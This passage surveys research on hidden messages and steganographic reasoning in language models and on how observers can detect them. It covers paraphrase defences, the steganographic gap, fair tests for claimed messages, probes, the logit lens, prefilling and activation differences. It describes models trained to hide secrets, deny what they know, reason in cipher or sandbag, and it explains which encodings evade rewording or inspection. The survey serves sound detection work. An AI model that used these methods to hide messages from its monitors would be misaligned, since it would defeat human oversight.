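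The two copies' scores differed by little more than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance with 1,500 attempts each. If rewording destroyed at least a fifth of any hidden notes, and every part of those notes was equally useful, then hidden notes could account for at most five times the observed difference, or about 7 points. The reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. In another comparison with a smaller base model, Anthropic trained the model to count to 3,000 before answering, and it did poorly. So the benefit came from what the traces contained, not just from the extra computation of writing more text.

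Anthropic later repeated the test on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, reports scores of 86.4 to 86.6 percent for the copies trained on original and reworded traces, and 16.3 percent for a copy trained on empty traces. Because rewording made so little difference, the results suggest that the wording of mathematical traces contains little useful hidden information.

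Anwar and colleagues point out that neither outcome of such a test is easy to interpret. If performance doesn't fall, the hidden notes may have survived the rewording. Or the base model may not have learned to read the code from a limited number of traces, in which case the original wording gave it no advantage. If performance does fall, the rewriter may have dropped legitimate steps, or the new style may be harder to learn.

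The rewording test has a more basic limitation in the thought experiment, because neither a keyed mark nor a message such as a door code for an accomplice helps solve a mathematics problem. Rewording would erase most marks and many messages without affecting the scores, so a model could include either in every trace and still pass the test.

### What survives rewording

A rewriter can replace "so" with "therefore", but it can't freely replace anything that the argument depends on. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number in cryptographic software. Even if the rewriter suspects that the choice of number carries a message, it may be unable to find another prime. It may also be too weak to replace an example someone chose to illustrate an abstract idea, or to tell whether it can safely swap two steps of a program.

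Such choices are much rarer than choices between synonyms, but a short message can be encoded in only a few. Ten independent choices among four equally likely options carry 20 bits, more than enough for the door code. The sequences of reasoning moves that Zhou and May studied are also part of an argument's structure, so rewording leaves them largely intact. The secret association that Ma and colleagues planted in reasoning traces survived paraphrasing too. A statistical preference for certain tokens is more fragile. MarkTune's mark, for example, mostly survived light paraphrasing but not heavy.

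Rewriters could make bolder changes, but this would somewhat lower the text's quality. Roger and Greenblatt also suggest penalising a model for text that is unusually hard to reword, such as a number that doesn't come from a standard source. Rewording is more useful as a precaution than as a detector, because it can destroy a hidden message without showing that there was one.

### Usable information

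Anwar and colleagues instead ask who benefits from reading a trace. Their steganographic gap builds on the concept of usable information.

In Shannon's information theory, an encrypted letter may contain as much information as the original, but it is useless to a reader who has neither the key nor unlimited time to search for it. Usable information measures only what a particular kind of reader can get out of a text.

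Let Y be the correct answer to a task, X what the reader already knows, and Z the trace. Let V be the set of strategies available to the reader, and let u(Y, c) be the score for answering c. The reader's best average score is

- without the trace, U(Y | X) = the maximum over strategies d in V of the average of u(Y, d(X))
- with the trace, U(Y | X, Z) = the maximum over strategies d in V of the average of u(Y, d(X, Z)).

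The usable information is the difference:

I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

The amount of information a reader can use from a reasoning trace can't be negative, because the reader can always ignore the trace. It is zero if the trace is in French and the reader knows only English. Translating the trace into English increases it, although translation adds no information in Shannon's sense.

The next step is to calculate I for two readers: a receiver, whose strategies include using the code, and a sentinel, whose strategies don't. The steganographic gap is I_rec − I_sen. Dividing it by I_rec gives the normalised gap, the fraction of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel misses.

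Suppose both readers get 40 percent of the answers right without the trace. With the trace, the receiver gets 90 percent right and the sentinel gets 55 percent. The usable information is 50 points for the receiver and 15 for the sentinel. The gap is therefore 35 points, and the normalised gap is 35/50 = 0.7.

Because the gap compares improvements, it depends on how accurate the sentinel is without the trace. A weaker sentinel might get 20 percent right without the trace and 75 percent with it. It would still do worse than the receiver, but it would have gained 55 points, so the gap would be −5 even though the trace hadn't changed.

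### Experiments with the gap

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had introduced themselves. In the simplest experiment, the receiver read a model's reasoning in plain English while the sentinel read a version with some words in ROT-13. With a sentinel of equal ability, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when every word was in English to 1 when every word was in cipher. With a much smaller model as the sentinel, the gap was negative when only a few words were in cipher, for the reason in the example above.

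They also used reinforcement learning to train models to track a coin through a series of flips. One model reasoned in plain language, one used a small set of code words, and one used a larger set that included the small set. The table shows the normalised gap for different pairs.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger code | Plain language | 0.92 |
| Larger code | Small code | 0.29 |
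| Small code | Plain language | 0.70 |
| Any of the three | The same model | About 0 |

The sentinel lacked two code words in both the second and third rows, but the gaps are very different. Counting missing code words is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the sentinel's performance.

In a more realistic experiment, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher about a program with a secret trigger, then tested which models could recover the trigger from the reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller when the sentinel was based on GPT-4.1 than when it was based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them read each other's codes, or that the newer models' stricter safeguards may have limited them.

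The gap also distinguishes a code from information that anyone can read. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries alone. The training data was biased by nationality, and the model learned to write in a more negative tone about applicants it was trained to reject. An untrained copy of the model predicted 88 percent of the decisions from the summaries, the same as the trained model, so there was no positive gap. The summaries conveyed information they didn't state, but reading it didn't require a private code.

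None of these codes used a cryptographic key, so a capable sentinel had a chance of decoding them. When Anwar and colleagues gave the sentinel more time to think about the coin traces, it worked out what the code words meant more often and the gap shrank. Extra thinking time should not noticeably help against a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key. The gap would stay large, as a measure of secrecy should, but the observer would be no closer to reading the message.

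### A fair sentinel and the right task

A positive gap is evidence of a hidden code only if the sentinel is as good as the receiver at everything except decoding. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a noisy measurement that contains no code. A receiver who interprets the measurement properly is right 69 percent of the time, while a sentinel who always gives the same answer is right 50 percent. The 19-point gap comes entirely from the poor choice of sentinel. A suspicious model could also hide a real code by deliberately doing badly, which would make the trace appear useless to it.

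The observer must also choose a task on which the hidden content matters. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues left the numbers in mathematical reasoning readable and encoded the words in ROT-13. The gap was near zero when the task was to find the answer, but large when the task was to notice remarks about being tested. They also prove that for any finite list of tasks, a sender can choose a message that produces no gap on any of them but a positive gap on some other task. Adding tasks can reduce the number of undetected messages, but never to zero.

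A test can also miss a hidden message if it leaves out information the receiver needs to use it. Suppose the hidden bit tells the receiver whether the right answer matches a coin toss or is its opposite. Someone who decodes the bit without seeing the coin learns nothing about the answer, so the gap is zero. A receiver who also sees the coin can work out the answer. Similarly, an instruction that matters only in a particular company's computer system might have no effect in a laboratory.

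The gap does not directly reveal a keyed mark that doesn't help with any task. Anwar and colleagues give watermarks as an example. The key-holder and the sentinel solve mathematics problems equally well with a marked trace, so the gap is zero however strong the mark is.

The observer could change the task to deciding whether a text carries the mark. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, either reader would be right 50 percent of the time by guessing. If the key-holder is always right and the sentinel can only guess, the gap is 50 points and the normalised gap is 1. Anwar and colleagues show that, for a key-holder who is always right and a sentinel with unlimited computing power, the normalised gap is 1 minus the total variation distance between marked and unmarked text. That distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two kinds of text, so this version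 of the gap connects directly to the classical definition of secrecy. But measuring it requires texts already labelled as marked or unmarked and a reader who has the key, and an outsider who suspects a mark has neither.

An outsider faces a similar problem with a message to an accomplice, since the accomplice is the receiver and is unlikely to take part in the experiment. The gap is most useful for steganographic reasoning, where the model reads its own notes and can act as the receiver. Even then, the observer must be able to give traces back to the model, so a collection of text isn't enough.

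### Searching for the key

An observer who gets no help from a key-holder cannot extract the message by trying every key, because there are far too many 128-bit keys.

An observer could still search a smaller set of possibilities, such as short keys, passwords or simple rules for reading a text. But a large search produces false discoveries. Suppose the observer tests a million wrong keys and counts every score with a p-value of 0.001 or less as a hit. Chance alone will produce about 1,000 hits. If the true key is also tested and scores well, it will be one of about 1,001 hits, and meeting the 0.001 threshold won't distinguish it from the others.

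An observer who tries many keys will also find messages by chance. If each wrong key turns a trace into a random four-digit number, about 100 of a million wrong keys will produce the door code the observer hoped to find. This is worse if the observer doesn't know what the message should be. There are about 11.9 million possible strings of five letters. If 10,000 of them are words, a million random strings will include about 840 words, and a motivated reader can probably connect some of them to the model or its developer.

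A stricter p-value threshold of 10⁻⁸ would keep the chance of even one false hit among a million keys to about 1 percent. This raises the bar from 3.1 standard deviations to about 5.6, which takes a little over three times as much text, because a signal measured in standard deviations grows with the square root of the text's length. Alternatively, the observer can retest the hits on fresh text. Of 1,000 false hits, about one will pass a second test at 0.001, and a third test will almost certainly eliminate it. The true key should keep passing if each test uses enough text.

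Both remedies require the observer to know how many possibilities the search covered, and people often underestimate that number. An analyst may test only one key but first decide which traces to include, whether to count punctuation, where to start reading and how to treat spelling variants. Twenty such yes-or-no decisions allow more than a million analyses. If the analyst makes them while looking at the results, a p-value of 0.001 means very little, even if the analyst never intended to search.

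### The Bible code

A disputed 1994 paper in *Statistical Science* shows how convincing such a result can look. Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg searched the Hebrew text of Genesis for hidden words spelled by letters at equal distances, such as every fiftieth letter. They reported that the names of famous rabbis who lived long after the text was written appeared unusually close to the rabbis' dates of birth or death.

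They also calculated the odds in a sensible way, by shuffling the dates among the rabbis about a million times and measuring how close the names and dates were each time. The names and dates were closer in the correct pairing than in nearly all of the shuffled ones, which gave a p-value of about 0.000016. The shuffled pairings served the same purpose as the decoy keys in the basin test.

In 1999, Brendan McKay, Dror Bar-Natan and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, which argued that the result reflected choices made in designing the experiment and collecting the data. A rabbi might be known by several names and titles, and a date can be written in several ways in Hebrew, so whoever compiled the list had a great deal of freedom. McKay and colleagues used that freedom to produce a similarly striking result from a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*.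 They found no sign of the effect in their new experiments on Genesis.

Shuffling the dates gave a valid p-value for a list fixed in advance, but it couldn't correct for choices made in compiling the list. Comparing a key with decoys has the same weakness. If a claimant has adjusted the decoder until their preferred key scored well on a set of traces, that key will outscore 999 decoys on the same traces even if the traces contain no message.

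### A fair test of a claimed message

Suppose someone claims that a model's reasoning carries a hidden message and says they have the key. A fair test would fix every choice before anyone collects the evidence.

1. The claimant writes down the key, the decoding program, the rules for selecting text and the result that will count as success. They publish a cryptographic hash of these files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. This commits the claimant without revealing the key.
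2. A third party collects new traces directly from the model, using prompts the claimant hasn't seen. The claimant can't supply the traces, because someone with the key could write marked text without the model.
3. The third party mixes the real key with 999 decoys generated in the same way. Whoever runs the decoder doesn't know which key is real.
4. The third party repeats the analysis on traces from unrelated models. This is necessary because Chang and colleagues found that an unlucky key can produce false positives far more often than its nominal rate.

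A test for a keyed mark succeeds if the real key ranks at or near the top for the suspicious model but not for the others.

A payload allows a more direct test. The third party puts a different random four-digit code in each of 20 prompts, and the claimant's program has to recover the codes from the reasoning alone. The third party should discard any trace that states the code openly, as Anwar and colleagues did in their experiment with the secret trigger. A guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so three or more correct codes out of 20 would occur by chance in about one in a billion tests. The decoder could therefore fail on most of the traces and still show that the message exists.

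A failed test is much weaker evidence. It is evidence only against a message that the tested key and decoder could read in the kind and amount of text that the third party collected. A test on 20 traces would miss a mark that takes 600,000 tokens to read, and any test would miss a message that the model writes only in response to a particular trigger, unless one of the prompts contained that trigger.

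## What can an observer who has the weights find out?

An observer who has the weights doesn't have to wait for the model to write something revealing. They can run it on any input, read every number it computes along the way, and compare it with the model the trainer started from. Suppose a bank downloads a fine-tuned version of an open model and wants to know whether its reasoning carries a hidden message. The bank could try to establish four separate things:

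- that someone changed the model
- that the change includes a hidden pattern, as well as any new skills and habits
- what the pattern says
- who can read it.

If the bank also downloads the original, it can compare the two files and see at once whether anyone changed the model. The other three are much harder to establish, and a method that establishes one of them may provide no information about the rest.

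### Why a shift in the output proves little

Hiding a message can require only very small changes to a model's probabilities. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas give an example in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*. A model always writes its most probable token, its top two candidates have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the message calls for the second. Training only has to bring both to about 0.4, with the second very slightly ahead. The relative entropy between the new probabilities and the old ones is then about 0.026 nats, which is less than Westphal and his colleagues would expect from ordinary fine-tuning.

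Westphal and colleagues use the same example for a message of 10 bits per token, but it understates how much the model's probabilities would have to change. Each token would have to convey one of 1,024 possible values, so the token needed would seldom be the second most likely candidate, and the model would usually have to promote a very improbable one. The example is more realistic for one bit per token, which is what their own models hid. Those models' probabilities shifted by more than the theoretical minimum, but still within the range that the researchers consider typical of heavy fine-tuning, so they looked for evidence inside the models.

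### Probes

For every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in Llama-8B. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one fact from such a list. It multiplies each activation hᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b to get a total s, and converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With two activations, (0.8, −0.3), weights (2, 1) and b = −0.5, the total is 0.8 and the probability is 69 percent. To train the probe, a researcher takes examples where the fact is already known and adjusts the weights and b until the probe's predictions fit the known answers.

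A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. A probe may find traces of a password in a harmless model because the password was in the prompt. Westphal and colleagues therefore compared each fine-tuned model with its base. They put 1,000 random four-letter secrets into prompts in plain text, had the models generate 32 tokens in reply to each, and recorded the activations in four layers. They trained the probes on 800 of the secrets and tested them on the other 200. The prompts used a kind of instruction that was not in the data used to train the models to hide secrets.

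Some probes predicted the hidden bits, which a defender could do only after working out the code. In the final layer, these probes were right 95 to 100 percent of the time for most of the fine-tuned models and about 60 percent of the time for the base models. Other probes predicted a numerical representation of the secret and didn't need the code. They also did better on the fine-tuned models, but by a smaller margin. The paper's abstract gives the overall advantage as up to 33 percent.

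Both kinds of probe needed the true secrets as training labels. A bank worried about passwords leaking from prompts can create these labels by planting its own passwords. An observer who suspects there is a hidden message but has no idea what it is about has nothing to label the examples with.

The probe for the bits may only be reading the next token just before the model writes it, because the final layer's activations determine that token and the token carries the bit. To separate this from detecting the secret, Westphal and colleagues trained further models on scrambled bits, so that nobody could recover the secret from the text alone. Across eight combinations of model, code and training method, the bit probes clearly beat the base model in only three, but the probes for the secret itself did so in six. In those six, the probes detected the secret's influence but could not recover the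 secret exactly. The cosine similarity between the predicted and true representations rose from between 0.25 and 0.35 to between 0.42 and 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The comparison would have been more convincing if it had included a control model fine-tuned on the same prompts but with ordinary replies. Any training on prompts that contain a secret might make a model attend more to the secret, even if the model never learns to leak it.

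### Reading the layers as text

A model's last step is to convert its final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to the activations h of an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(h)).

Here norm rescales the activations, the matrix W turns them into scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result shows what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. This result often makes sense because each layer adds its output to a running total, so the middle layers represent words much as the last layer does.

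Fang and Marks used the logit lens on their model that reasons in ROT-13. ROT-13 is one of the easiest ciphers, since it has no key and a person can undo it by hand, but none of the open models they tried could reason in it when only asked to. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on 85,500 of its own responses, with the reasoning converted to ROT-13 and the answers left in English. The fine-tuned model correctly answered 72 percent of 50 two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state where a famous writer was born.

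While the model was partway through an encoded word, the logit lens often showed the same word in English. This worked best around layer 58 of 80. Fang and Marks built an automatic decoder from it:

1. At each token, take the most likely word according to layer 58, keep it only if the lens is confident, and drop repeats.
2. Tell a small model that the resulting transcript is corrupted, and have it write out a legible version.
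3. To measure accuracy, have a larger model compare this version with the true reasoning on a scale from 0 to 10.

For a question about the president in 1905, the raw transcript included "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". Fang and Marks call the accuracy of the finished reconstructions substantial. The grader scored layer 58 much higher than layer 40. Dropping the uncertain words raised the scores significantly, but averaging over neighbouring layers barely helped.

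The decoder doesn't need the cipher, decoded examples or the base model. However, Fang and Marks chose layer 58 because its transcripts best matched the true text, which a real observer wouldn't have. This is probably a minor problem, since the transcripts from later layers look much more like English, and an observer could pick the most legible layer.

The method works because the model apparently still reasoned in English and converted that reasoning to ROT-13 near the end. Fang and Marks warn that their training may have encouraged this. They changed the model only lightly and trained it on translations of its own reasoning, so the easiest solution was to keep the old process and add a cipher. A code that developed during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English words.

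The earlier layers can even contain information that contradicts what the model writes. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model wrote that no one had done so, but the logit lens showed clear signs that it had detected the injection, which grew weaker in the final layers.

These results are most relevant to steganographic reasoning. If a model tracks which cup a ball is under while writing about tea, it has to represent the ball's position somewhere, and the logit lens might show the cup's number between two words about tea. The lens would reveal much less about a keyed mark. It would show "so" and "therefore" with their probabilities, but the choice between them has no further meaning for the model to represent.

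### Getting a model to give up its secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared tools that read a model's activations with methods that use only its input and output. They fine-tuned models to use a piece of information while denying they knew it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third gave advice suited to a man or a woman while claiming not to know the user's gender. A smaller model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret, knowing what sort of secret it was.

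Besides the logit lens, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a few active features from a very large set. People or other models can often describe what a feature stands for. Prefilling was the best of the methods that need no access to activations. The auditor writes the opening of the model's answer, up to the point where the secret would come, and the model completes it. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message instead.

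The table shows how the methods did when the auditor confronted the model directly.

| Secret | Prefilling and its variant | Reading the activations |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Largely ineffective, but better when the auditor asked for the word in another language | Largely ineffective |
| An encoded instruction | Over 90% success | Better than the conversation alone, but worse than prefilling |
| The user's gender | Over 90% success | Better than the conversation alone, but worse than prefilling |

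Reading the activations worked less well because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little trace of it in the activations. It worked better on ordinary questions, where the model was using the secret. The same tools gave the auditor almost no help when Cywiński and colleagues used them on the original models, so the signal came from the fine-tuning.

Prefilling works when a model can put its secret into words. A model hiding a door code given in its prompt can presumably do that, and so can one that tracks a ball while writing an essay, when an observer cuts off the essay and makes it name the cup. But a student model that learned a keyed mark from examples has never seen the key. It has only learned to prefer some words over others, so even if it cooperated fully, it could not state the key or say what those preferences are for.

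### Comparing activations with the base model

The most direct way to find out what fine-tuning has added is to subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the differences in a middle layer separately for each of the first five tokens, then translated the averages into words with the logit lens and a similar tool. They also added an enlarged average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday questions. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with something like a baking manual.

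They gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the training had been for. The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models.

| What the agent had | Found the general aim | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

One of the 33 models was a subliminal learning model that had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. The agent identified the connection to cats from the activation differences alone. Someone reading the training data would have seen only numbers, so in this case an observer with the weights could find something that was not apparent from the text.

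The method depends on the training data having a common theme. If every example is about baking, a constant bias toward baking can improve the model's predictions, and that bias remains when the model is given text about something else. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated web text, the agent could no longer reliably name even the general aim of the fine-tuning. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

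A student trained on marked mathematical reasoning would probably look like a model trained on mathematics. The key might favour "so" after one phrase and "hence" after another, but such preferences have no common theme, so they should largely cancel out in the average. A student trained on unmarked reasoning would give nearly the same result.

### Comparing probabilities

The two models' probabilities are more informative about a mark. For any text y, an observer with both sets of weights can compute

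L = ln p_new(y) − ln p_old(y),

the logarithm of how much more probable the text is under the fine-tuned model. A standard theorem of statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that no test is better than this one at deciding which of two known models wrote a text. If the models differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token, then L averages 10 for a text of 1,000 tokens by the fine-tuned model. This corresponds to a text that is about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the original. So an observer who has both models, and knows the prompt, can recognise the marked model's writing without the key, at least as reliably as the key-holder. But the test would work equally well if the trainer had hidden nothing, so it doesn't show that there is a mark.

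The observer can also compute exactly which words have become more likely after each common phrase, without collecting thousands of samples. A list of these words would let them score new texts roughly as the key-holder does. To show that the list came from a key and not from ordinary training, they would need a second student trained on unmarked traces, like the one Chang and colleagues had.

The key should stay secret if the student learned only from text marked with a secure pseudorandom function. Anyone who could extract the key from the student's weights could also recover it from marked text, by training a new student on the text and extracting the key from that student's weights. A secure function prevents this, so it also prevents extracting the key from the original student's weights. The contents of a message that the trainer encrypted before training are safe for the same reason.

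### When the difference between the weights is the key

GaussMark's key is the random noise added to the model's weights. An observer who has both the original and the marked weights can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it to detect the mark in new texts or forge it. Block and colleagues describe adding the noise when the model generates text, which suits a company that runs the model itself and publishes neither set of weights.

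In the thought experiment, a trainer who starts from a public model can't hide the original from the observer. The trainer could fine-tune the model privately before adding the key, so that subtracting the original weights gives the key plus the changes from fine-tuning. But GaussMark's noise on Qwen3-4B was as large as the weights, and fine-tuning usually changes weights by far less, so the result would still be mostly the key.

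Reinforcement learning can leak part of the key even if the trainer uses it only in the scoring program. Suppose the reward is GaussMark's statistic ψ(y) = ⟨ξ, g(y)⟩ / (σ‖g(y)‖), where ξ is the key, σ the size of the noise and g(y) the text's gradient. The first training step changes the weights by Δ = η × the average of ψ(y)g(y), where η is the step size. The inner product of this change with the key is

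⟨Δ, ξ⟩ = ησ × the average of ψ(y)²‖g(y)‖,

which is never negative. The weights therefore start to move towards the key, and an observer who subtracts the original gets a blurred copy of it. How useful the copy is after a full training run, with other rewards and penalties involved, is an open question. The same calculation doesn't apply to a reward based on a pseudorandom function, where there is no list of numbers for the weights to move towards.

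### Patterns designed to resist inspection

In all of these experiments, the researchers built the models themselves and knew what the tools were supposed to find. That is the only way to check the tools, but it can make them look better than they are. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the models that hid a word or a gender without mixing in unrelated conversations. The activations became so biased towards the secret that reading them was unrealistically effective for finding the hidden word. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated data. Minder and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and advise against treating narrowly trained models as realistic examples.

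None of the trainers in these experiments tried to defeat the tools that read activations. Cywiński and colleagues trained their models to withstand direct questions, but not the logit lens. Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that a purpose-built training method might avoid detection by linear probes. Anyone designing such a method would have to prepare for probes they hadn't seen, since an observer can always train new ones. But proofs that backdoors can be undetectable in two special kinds of network show that having all the weights doesn't guarantee an observer will find anything.

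A pattern is harder to hide from an observer who has the weights if the model has to use its meaning. If the model writes hidden notes and uses them later, the notes must appear in its activations in some usable form. An observer who misses them with a linear probe or the logit lens can try other tools, including the model itself. But the model can write a keyed mark or an encrypted message without representing what it means.

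An observer also can't tell from the weights who the intended reader is. If a fresh copy of the model can decode the hidden content, so can anyone who has the model. Otherwise, the reader presumably has a separate key, and finding that person would take an ordinary investigation into who prepared the training data or ran the scoring program.

In a more demanding test, one team would train pairs of models on the same problems, giving only one model in each pair a keyed pattern and trying to make the two hard to tell apart. A second team would get the weights and the original model, and try to identify the model with the pattern in each pair. If they guessed, they would get all of ten pairs right about once in 1,000 attempts. None of the experiments described here used this test.
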